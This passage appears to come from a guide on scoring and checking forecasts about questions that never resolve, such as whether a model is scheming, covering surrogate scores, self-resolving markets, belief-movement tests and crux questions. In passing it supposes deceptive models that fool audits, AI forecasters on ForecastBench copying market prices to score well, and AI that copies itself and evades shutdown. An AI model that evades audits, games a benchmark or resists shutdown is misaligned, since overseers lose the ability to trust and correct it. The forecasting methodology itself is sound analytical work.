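if the quick audit says no: [(1 − e₁) S(no) − e₀ S(yes)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Suppose an audit misses 20% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. A 70% forecast that a model is deceptive has a Brier score of 0.09 if the model is deceptive and 0.49 if it is honest. The corrected score is (0.9 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.7 = −0.024 if the audit flags the model, and (0.8 × 0.49 − 0.1 × 0.09) / 0.7 = 0.547 if it does not. The audit flags a deceptive model 80% of the time, so the average corrected score for a deceptive model is 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547 = 0.09, which matches the score based on the true answer. Without the correction, the average would be 0.17.

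A single corrected score means little, as the negative number shows. The correction works only on average over many questions, and only if the audit's mistakes are unrelated to the forecaster's. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to the deceptive models that the audit catches but 10% to those it misses, because the same tricks fool both. Her real average Brier score on the deceptive models is 0.17, but her average corrected score is −0.20, which is better than a perfect forecaster's score of 0. This kind of overlap is likely with models that hide their aims.

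Liu and Chen also extended the method to cases where there is no audit, only other forecasters. Their procedure estimates the forecasters' error rates from how often they agree. It requires many questions and knowledge of whether "yes" or "no" is the more common answer. It also assumes that, among questions with the same true answer, one forecaster's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If three forecasters all miss the same 30 deceptive models, the procedure will count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

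When the errors are mostly independent, scores of this kind can pick out good forecasters. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested proxy scores, surrogate scores and three others on 14 sets of human forecasts. They ranked people without using any outcomes, kept the top 10% (or the top ten people, if that was more), and combined their forecasts. The combined forecasts were significantly and consistently more accurate than those from four existing methods, including a plain average of everyone's forecasts. The choice among the five scores made no significant difference.

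### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, looks for answers that are more common than people expect. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each one. A respondent's score has two parts:

- **Information score:** the logarithm of the share of people who chose the same answer, divided by the (geometric) average of the shares that people predicted for it.
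- **Prediction score:** a penalty that grows with the distance between the respondent's predicted shares and the real ones, and is zero for a perfect prediction.

Suppose a survey asks whether a model is scheming. Every respondent predicts that 15% will say yes, but 30% do. The information score is ln(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.69 for "yes" and ln(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19 for "no". The minority answer scores higher, so the method doesn't simply reward agreeing with the majority.

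The method assumes that people who hold an opinion treat their own view as evidence that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than other people do. To someone who holds an opinion, the average prediction of how common it is therefore tends to look too low. This makes their honest answer the one they should think most likely to be more common than predicted.

The method assumes many respondents who start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. It can work when the majority is wrong, but it doesn't distinguish good evidence from bad. If 30% of respondents have read a persuasive but mistaken article about scheming, and the rest don't know how widely it has spread, "yes" will be surprisingly common because of the article's mistake.

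### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose asking forecasters one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and then adds one of their own. After every forecast, there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else's pay depends on whether they moved the forecast towards the final one. If a forecaster changes the previous forecast p to q, and the final forecast is r, the payment is proportional to

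r ln(q / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

For example, someone who raises the forecast from 20% to 30% earns 0.082 if the market closes at 40% and loses 0.026 if it closes at 20%.

The final forecast is used in place of the true answer because the final forecaster has seen everyone else's reports. An early forecaster might try to mislead later ones, but if enough people with their own evidence forecast in between, her influence on the final forecast will be too small to make that worthwhile. If nobody adds information, the forecast never moves and nobody whose reward depends on it earns anything, so forecasters have little reason to agree without doing any work.

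Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational, share a prior, and have pieces of evidence that are independent once the true answer is fixed. The independence condition fails if everyone relies on the same flawed safety test. Suppose the first forecaster reads the test and moves the forecast from 20% to 5%. If everyone after her reads the same test and leaves the forecast at 5%, she is paid in full even though her forecast was wrong.

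*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical that an ordinary market could settle at its own final price. Without an outcome to pay out on, the price would have nothing to anchor it, as in a financial bubble. The survey describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market turned out to be right about 75% of the findings. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so the market's success doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had known it would settle at the final prices.

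### Market prices and the dispute over copying

The price on an ordinary prediction market can also stand in for the outcome until the question resolves. If a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens costs 30 cents, the implied probability is 30%. A forecaster who said 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.22, and one who said 60% has 0.30. A forecaster who knows something the traders don't will score badly until the traders learn it.

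Market prices are least reliable for the most distant risks. If the price of extinction by 2100 is 1%, a trader who is certain that humanity will survive can earn only about 1% over 74 years by betting against it. A savings account would pay more, so the trader has little reason to correct the price. Traders who think the price is too low also have little reason to bet, because nobody could collect if extinction happened.

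Anyone who has seen the price can also get the best possible interim score by repeating it. A dispute about ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, centres on this problem. The institute sets 500 questions every two weeks, half based on data series such as stock prices and half taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Systems in the main tournament can see the market's forecast as it stood about ten days before their own is due.

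ForecastBench has a partial defence against copying. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench data, the benchmark calculates market scores from resolved questions and uses the market price to measure how hard each question was. It subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's own Brier score. A forecaster who submitted exactly that price would get zero, and only one who improved on it would do better.

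The institute itself first reported the copying in October 2025, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, then the best AI system on the leaderboard, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The overall difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), but this doesn't show that the two are equal. The institute warned that the superforecasters had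 last made forecasts in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024 and had barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. It also objected that the institute had not examined whether the leading systems were forecasting or just processing market prices. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still lead individual AI systems on Metaculus as well.

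Dominus calculated what copying would score on ForecastBench's market questions. The scores use the Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always guessing 50% scores 50 on this index and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, with the price | 68.1 |
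| Copying the price the forecasters saw | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Simple copying therefore can't explain Cassi's score, although the system may well start from the price and adjust it. Most systems' accuracy seems to come almost entirely from the price. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. Only Cassi and the superforecasters did significantly better, and neither result would remain significant after correcting for 527 tests. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and their result rests on only 57 resolved market questions. Dominus's analysis has not been peer reviewed.

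A safety team that wants an AI system's opinion on an open question can borrow one part of ForecastBench's design. The team can ask the system the same question in two separate sessions, including its own current estimate in only one of the prompts, and block the system's access to published forecasts. If seeing the estimate moves the system's answer most of the way to it, the team should not count that answer as another forecaster's opinion.

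## Checking how an estimate moves over time

If a team keeps its old estimates when new results lead it to revise them, it can check the revisions without knowing the outcome or comparing them with other forecasters' estimates. Each record of revisions takes weeks or months to build up, and a team usually needs many records before it can conclude anything.

### Expecting to change your mind

Suppose Grace, a safety researcher, gives a 30% chance that a model is scheming, but expects better tests to bring her estimate to 40% next year. If she has good grounds for expecting that, she already has good grounds for 40%, so she should say 40% now. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, which means that a rational forecaster's expected future probability equals the present one.

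Grace can still expect to change her mind, as long as the possible changes balance. Suppose she thinks an audit has a 25% chance of raising her estimate to 60% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 20%. The average is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%, which matches her present estimate. If she thought the two results equally likely, the average would be 40%, and her 30% would be inconsistent with her own expectations. (This is the rule of total probability, applied to her future estimates.)

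The rule is about the average change, so the most likely change can still be in a known direction. Grace, for example, will probably lower her estimate after the audit. Similarly, a forecast that some developer will report a scheming model by the end of 2030 should fall slightly with each month that passes without a report and jump if one appears. After a year without a report, the forecast will have declined steadily even if the forecaster has made no mistake.

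A team can do this check on the day it makes an estimate. Each member lists the values the estimate might have in a year and the probability of each, then compares the average, weighted by those probabilities, with today's estimate.

### Movement and uncertainty

A log of past estimates shows only one of the paths that the estimates could have taken, so nobody can compute the average over all of them. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found a way to test the logs that people actually have. They define two quantities:

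- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in the probability.
- **Uncertainty** is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is its value at the start of the log minus its value at the end.

For a Bayesian, who revises beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require, the expected movement in an estimate equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Intuitively, a rational person changes her mind because she is learning something, so large changes should on average leave her more certain.

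The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster moves from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, and the martingale property makes the average of p − q zero, so the average of the whole expression is zero too. The expression is positive when an estimate moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away, so a forecaster whose estimates tend to drift back towards 50% has excess movement.

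Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with someone who watches two fair coin tosses and tracks the probability that both land heads.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

Each row is equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, also 3/16, and it falls to zero by the end. A Bayesian who starts at 25% on any question that eventually resolves has the same expected movement, however the evidence arrives.

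### Why one log proves little

Suppose Grace's estimates over five months are 30%, 45%, 25%, 40% and 30%.

| Revision | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% → 45% | 0.0225 | −0.0375 | +0.060 |
| 45% → 25% | 0.0400 | +0.0600 | −0.020 |
| 25% → 40% | 0.0225 | −0.0525 | +0.075 |
| 40% → 30% | 0.0100 | +0.0300 | −0.020 |
| Total | 0.095 | 0 | +0.095 |

Grace has changed her estimate four times and is exactly as uncertain as when she began. Her log is only weak evidence that she is reacting to noise. Her initial uncertainty was 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so a Bayesian in her position would expect a total movement of 0.21 by the time the question resolved. Her estimate has moved less than half that amount so far.

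A single log is suspicious only if it contains far more movement than this. Augenblick and Rabin derive a limit that a Bayesian's movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. For a starting estimate of 30%, the limit is about 2.5, and Grace would need roughly 100 more revisions like these to reach it. The limit is cautious because it must hold for every possible pattern of evidence. For a starting estimate of 50%, the formula gives 2.69, but Augenblick and Rabin think the true limit is closer to 1.31.

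Moving an estimate back and forth can also be rational. In another of the paper's examples, two politicians take turns giving speeches, and the first to make a gaffe loses the election. If each speech has a 25% chance of a gaffe and the campaign is long, the first politician's chance of winning is 43% before he speaks and 57% once he has spoken safely. It returns to 43% when his opponent gets through her speech. There is a 42% chance that the first three speeches pass without a gaffe. In that case, an ideal observer moves from 43% to 57%, back to 43% and then to 57% again, and is no more certain of the winner than at the start.

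To get a useful result, a team has to pool many logs. It calculates the excess movement of every revision, then divides the average by its standard error. If everyone is a Bayesian, this ratio should usually fall between −2 and 2. Grace's four revisions alone would give 1.08. The test doesn't require any of the questions to resolve, so it is suitable for questions about scheming or extinction.

This calculation is unreliable when the revisions are few or all tiny. Based on simulations, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only if the total movement across all logs is at least 3. A team would need about 32 logs like Grace's to reach that total, which eight people could produce by tracking four questions each. But if they track the same questions, they will react to the same news, so their logs will not be independent, and the standard error has to allow for this.

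### How much real forecasters move

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to almost 600,000 estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The movement in these estimates was 20% greater than the uncertainty reduction, far more than chance would explain. For prices on a sports betting exchange, the excess was only about 5%.

Excess movement also seems to be a personal trait. Among volunteers who made more estimates than average, those with the most excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have the most in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71. A team with enough records could therefore identify members who are too easily swayed. The project paid volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

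Several habits can make an estimate move too much or too little. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability that a model is scheming at 20%, and a test then gives a result that is four times as likely if the model is scheming as if it is not. The table applies Augenblick and Rabin's model of four common errors to this case.

| Forecaster | New estimate | Usual effect on movement |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | None |
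| Counts the new evidence twice | 80% | Too much |
| Gives earlier evidence half its weight | 67% | Too much |
| Gives the new evidence half its weight | 33% | Too little |
| Counts earlier evidence twice | 20% | Too little |

Forgetting earlier evidence does the most damage when it happens repeatedly. In a simulation with 20 pieces of evidence, forecasters who discounted their previous position by 5% at each step had 14% excess movement, and those who discounted it by 25% had 144%. A researcher who reads each new paper on deception without rereading her notes on the last one may be making this mistake.

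Estimates on questions that resolve slowly may be especially prone to excess movement. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. Most news about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is weak evidence, so a forecaster who follows it daily has many chances to overreact. If decisive evidence arrives, the same forecaster may not move far enough. These two errors can cancel out in a pooled test, so a team should also check its reactions to weak and strong evidence separately.

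### The Martingale Score

Another way to use the martingale property is to ask whether a forecaster's starting estimate predicts the direction of the next change. In December 2025, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, did this for language models. They fitted a straight line to many pairs of estimates:

change in estimate = M × starting estimate + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a Bayesian. If M is positive, high estimates tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which suggests that the model's reasoning reinforces its initial view. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, an estimate that starts at 80% will on average move 6 percentage points further upwards than one that starts at 20%. A negative score means estimates tend to return towards the middle, as they do when a forecaster overreacts.

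He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from a debating forum, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. Another AI model read each step of the reasoning and judged how confident it sounded. When the models reasoned on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 on the forecasting questions, 0.086 on the papers and 0.103 on the opinions. These figures measure a single step, so the effect could build up over a long chain of reasoning.

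Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. Across all subjects, the average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. Having two copies of a model debate may work better, since none of the 18 debate scores on forecasting questions differed significantly from zero.

On the forecasting questions, Martingale Scores further from zero went with worse accuracy. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. When models reasoned on their own, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just below that, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above it. This is encouraging because the Martingale Score can be computed without knowing outcomes, but the models were barely better than guessing. He et al. did not find the same relationship for the conference papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are erratic.

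The Martingale Score can't detect a forecaster who drifts by the same amount on every question. If a model's estimates all rise by 5 points, the line is flat and M is zero. A team should also check the average change, after wording its questions so that "yes" always means more danger. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, some forecasters started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 logs, the average change detected this error 52% of the time, and the movement test detected it 6% of the time.

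### When the reports are noisy

Both tests assume that the recorded number is what the forecaster believes. But someone whose belief has not changed might write 30% one week and 35% the next. The second number is too high by accident, so the third will probably be lower, and the reversal will look like overreaction.

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) derives the size of this bias and a way to remove it. If the random error in each report has variance σ², it adds 2σ² to the expected movement of every revision and pushes the Martingale Score below zero. For example, if Grace's belief had stayed at 30% throughout her log and her reports were typically off by 11 points, the error alone would produce about 0.095 of expected movement.

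To correct the Martingale Score, Akke and colleagues predict each change from the estimate one step before the change starts. The random error in that earlier report is unrelated to the errors in the two reports that make up the change, so it can't create a false pattern. To correct the movement measure, they calculate how strongly each change tends to reverse the one before it, and subtract the amount that random error would explain. They tried both corrections on a simulated ideal Bayesian with noisy reports. The uncorrected tests made it look irrational, with a Martingale Score of −0.035 and excess movement of 0.024 per step. After correction, neither figure differed significantly from zero.

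The correction for movement can remove too much. Someone who really overreacts to every headline and recovers a month later will also show reversals, and the correction will treat them as noise. In Grace's log, it subtracts about 0.05 per revision, twice her average excess, but this doesn't show that her beliefs were steady. Augenblick and Rabin argue that a test should detect random fluctuations in a person's actual beliefs.

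Asking people the same question twice, as in a consistency check, also measures the noise directly if no relevant news has come out in between. The average squared difference between the two answers estimates 2σ², the amount to subtract from the movement of each revision.

Akke and colleagues applied the corrected tests to five language models that were choosing chemistry and biology experiments, and found that the models overreacted to new data but showed no entrenchment. This is compatible with the earlier finding by He and colleagues, whose models were mostly reasoning without new evidence, while these received fresh results at every step. Random errors in the reports can't explain the earlier finding, because they would have lowered its scores. A team that relies on a language model for estimates should therefore test the model in the way the team will use it.

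### Do AI timelines drift predictably?

Critics of AI forecasting sometimes say that the predicted date keeps moving in a foreseeable direction, so forecasters should have moved it already. One place to test this is the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which the user Anthony opened in January 2020. "Weakly general" means that a single system can pass several tests, including a Turing test and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, according to *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* The last row of the table comes from Metaculus's list of questions about AGI.

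| Date | Median forecast | Time left until the median |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | 32 months |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | 21 months |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |

The median forecast date moved six months earlier between February and August 2025, then moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026. Extrapolating the first shift would have given the wrong direction for the second. The second shift is the kind critics have in mind, because the date slipped by more than the 11 months that had passed.

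A forecaster's expected date can keep slipping even if she reasons well. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected dates, however erratic, can be highly likely for some Bayesian. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a system that has not yet arrived has a one-in-three chance of arriving at the end of each year. Her expected wait is then always three years. If the system arrives after one year, it is two years earlier than she expected. If it does not, her expected date moves back by one year. The average change is 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0, so her estimates satisfy the martingale property. Yet until the system arrives, her expected date moves back by a year every year.

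The forecaster's stated spread, meaning how uncertain she says she is about the date, makes it possible to test how her estimate moves. For a Bayesian, the expected squared movement of the expected date equals the expected fall in the date's variance. The forecaster in this example starts with a variance of 6 square years. After a year, there is a one-in-three chance that the variance is zero and a two-in-three chance that it is still 6, so the expected fall is 2. Her expected squared movement is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1, which is also 2. If she had claimed to know the date to within a few months, the same movement would be strong evidence against her calibration.

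The Metaculus forecasts covered a wide range of dates. In February 2025, they gave a 50% chance that the date would fall between December 2025 and March 2032. By July the range had narrowed and ended in May 2030, and at the end of August it ran from January 2026 to June 2030. If the August forecast was roughly bell-shaped, its variance was over 10 square years. A 16-month shift, squared, is 1.8 square years, so the forecast could move that far five times without the sum of the squared shifts exceeding the variance.

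The August forecast also implies how much later the median should have moved if the only news had been that no such system had arrived. If the probability was spread evenly between the published points, forecasters gave a 36% chance of arrival by 26 July 2026. Ruling that out leaves 64%, so the new median is the date by which the August forecast gave a 68% chance of arrival (36% plus half of 64%), which is in the middle of 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier, so forecasters seem to have delayed their date by less than the passage of time alone would have required.

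This calculation is rough, and the Metaculus forecast combines the views of many people. The number of forecasters grew from 1,674 to about 1,800 over the period, and some may not have updated their old forecasts. The figures therefore show only that the slip from April 2027 to August 2028 is poor evidence of irrationality, not that the forecasters are rational. A critic could still argue that 36% was too high, but that objection concerns calibration rather than drift.

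A better test would track the probability that the system arrives by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030. Arrival by a fixed date is a yes-or-no question, so the martingale property applies directly to the probability, and forecasters no longer have to state the spread separately. A team that forecasts dates should record a few such probabilities alongside each median. One question still gives only one log, so the test would have to pool logs from many questions.

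### How a bad forecaster can pass

Suppose Hugo answers 30% to 100 questions and never revises his answers. His movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero, so he has no excess movement. His Martingale Score can't be calculated because his starting estimates are all the same. If they differed from question to question but never changed, the score would be zero. He could have ignored every experiment of the past five years, and neither test would reveal it. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who misses a piece of evidence looks just like a Bayesian who never had access to it. They also show that low movement in a single log never proves that a forecaster is too stubborn.

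Once the questions resolve, the team can sometimes expose Hugo by adding a final move to 0% or 100% to each log. If 30 of the 100 events happen, his average movement is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which equals his initial uncertainty, so he passes again. If 60 happen, the average is 0.33 and he fails. For questions that stay open, the team has to look at his reasons instead. It could choose an important result from the past year and ask him how far that result should have moved his estimate and why it didn't.

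A forecaster who consistently misreads evidence can also pass. If Grace wrongly believes that a certain test is good at detecting scheming, she may revise her estimates exactly as a Bayesian with that belief would. The movement test also misses predictable revisions that start at 50%, where the factor 2p − 1 is zero. Someone who always moves from 50% to 75% violates the martingale property, but her excess movement is zero.

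A well-calibrated forecaster can fail a check on how her estimates move over time. If she reports only what the latest test implies and ignores all the earlier ones, she can still be calibrated, but her estimates will swing back and forth for as long as the tests continue. She is wasting evidence that would have improved her discrimination, and a calibration test would not reveal this.

The tests are more informative if the team records estimates on dates set in advance, such as the first Monday of each month. If people record an estimate only when they feel like changing it, the log may overrepresent the periods when they were excited. Each entry should include the evidence behind any change, and the team should start a new log if the estimate changes because of a new definition or estimation model. It is best not to reward low movement, since the easiest way to achieve it is to stop paying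 attention to the question.

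## Finding nearer questions that bear on the distant one

A team can learn more from changes in its estimates if it says in advance which events should cause them. It can look for questions that will resolve within a few years and bear on the distant question, then write down what it will believe after each possible answer. Forecasters call these nearer questions cruxes.

Suppose Iris gives a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. For a nearer question, she asks whether an outside evaluator will report by the end of 2028 that a released model copied itself to another computer without permission, and she gives this a 20% chance. If an evaluator reports this by then, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 13%, and if not, she will lower it to 3%.

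Iris has to choose only three of these numbers, because the rule of total probability fixes the fourth. Her estimate after a "no" must be (0.05 − 0.2 × 0.13) / 0.8, or 3%.

The report could reveal something about how AI systems behave, or how well developers control them, that will still matter decades later, even though the model in it will be obsolete long before 2100 and its copying need not lead to a catastrophe. Iris's numbers imply that such a report has a 52% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and an 18% chance if it is not. If she doesn't believe the report is almost three times as likely in the first case, she should change her numbers before committing to them.

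### Value of information

The value of information is how far the answer to one question is expected to change the probability of another. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, measure it in log scores. If an answer moves an estimate from p to q, the gain is

q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

When the answer to a nearer question moves a forecaster's estimate on the distant question from p to q, the gain is how much better she expects to score by reporting q instead of p, once she believes q. The value of information is the average gain over the nearer question's two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. A simpler version averages the squared change in the estimate, which gives the expected improvement in the Brier score.

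| | Probability | New estimate | Gain in log score | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report appears | 20% | 13% | 0.0477 | 0.0064 |
| No report appears | 80% | 3% | 0.0049 | 0.0004 |
| Average | | 5% | 0.0134 | 0.0016 |
| Learning the distant answer itself | | 0% or 100% | 0.1985 | 0.0475 |

Iris's question therefore has 6.8% of the greatest possible value on the institute's measure and 3.4% on the simpler one. The log version gives more weight to changes in small probabilities, so a team should say which version it used.

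A question can have a low value of information even if one of its answers would be alarming. If Iris gave the report only a 0.1% chance of appearing, learning whether it appears would hardly affect her expected score, even if seeing it would worry her a great deal. She should still write down what she would believe if it appeared, because such an event is easy to dismiss when nobody has planned for it.

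### Conditional trees

Forecasting platforms have hundreds of questions about AI, but people often write them because the events are interesting in themselves. McCaslin and colleagues tried to find more informative questions by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each.

Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They then suggested events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, often 2030, and would raise their estimate a lot. They chose the best one, said how much it would change their estimate, and repeated the exercise for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and shows the probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

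The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these judgments to choose questions for a longer survey, which allowed about 20 minutes per question. By the end, seven or eight superforecasters had rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows the five best from the interviews and the two best from the platforms.

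| Question | Source | Share of greatest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge the world's response ineffective | Interviews | 6.3% |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.7% |
| By 2050, developers try to shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | Interviews | 1.6% |
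| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | Interviews | 1.4% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| An AI system passes a demanding Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due in 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those due later, they were eleven times as informative, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). This suggests that deliberately looking for informative questions works better than using popular ones that weren't selected for informativeness.

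The ranking within the interview questions is much less certain. The score for the question about voting, travel and money comes mainly from one superforecaster, for whom it had 25% of the greatest possible value, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. This superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

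The one-minute judgments also seem to have been a poor filter. The question with the highest score had failed the first screening, but the researchers added it to a later survey. There may be better questions among the 62 that were never examined for longer.

Eleven experts, most of them more worried about AI, rated some of the same questions. They found those resolving between 2040 and 2070 about nine times as informative as those resolving in 2030 (p = 0.043). The question they rated highest, at 14.7% of the maximum possible value, was whether there will still be no safely aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070. A team that wants answers soon therefore has to accept less informative questions.

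A team can learn more from several nearer questions together than from a single one. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about every combination of answers to four of the questions. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk would rise to about eleven times its present level if all four events happened, and fall to about a third of that level if none did.

### The adversarial collaboration

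An adversarial collaboration brings together people who disagree and asks them to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were AI safety researchers or other specialists who were concerned about AI.

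The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, so the debate was not the only cause of even this small convergence.

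Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked for about an hour's work on four questions. The table gives some of the strongest questions that resolve by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent.

| Question | Group | Chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Share of greatest possible value |
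|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.4% |
| The same finding by METR or a similar group | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
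| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |

The best question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants expect their peers to do so only in response to important new evidence. But the question doesn't identify that evidence, and nobody will change their mind if everyone waits for others to do it first. A team would do better to write a question about what those peers might learn.

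Some popular indicators had no value for the median member of either group. These included whether the US economy will grow by at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the US government will require tests of AI systems before release. Participants pointed out that faster growth might mean that AI was becoming more powerful, which is worrying, or that people were controlling it well enough to use it, which is reassuring.

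The finding about copying, resources and shutdown did most to bring the two sides together. The organisers measured this by pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant, which made 121 pairs, and calculating how far each pair would disagree after each answer. They illustrate the result with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
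|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If there is such a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If there is no such finding | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, which the organisers combine into 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of 21.48 points, 1.2 less than now. They seem to have applied a 5.35% fall in a log-score measure of disagreement to the current gap of 22.7 points. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives 21.7, a fall of only about 1 point.

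Either way, Blake and Yael are expected to converge only because evaluators might find nothing, which would make Yael less worried. A positive finding would raise both estimates and leave them further apart in percentage points. A team should therefore look at the gap after each possible answer as well as the average gap.

### Why the expected gains are small

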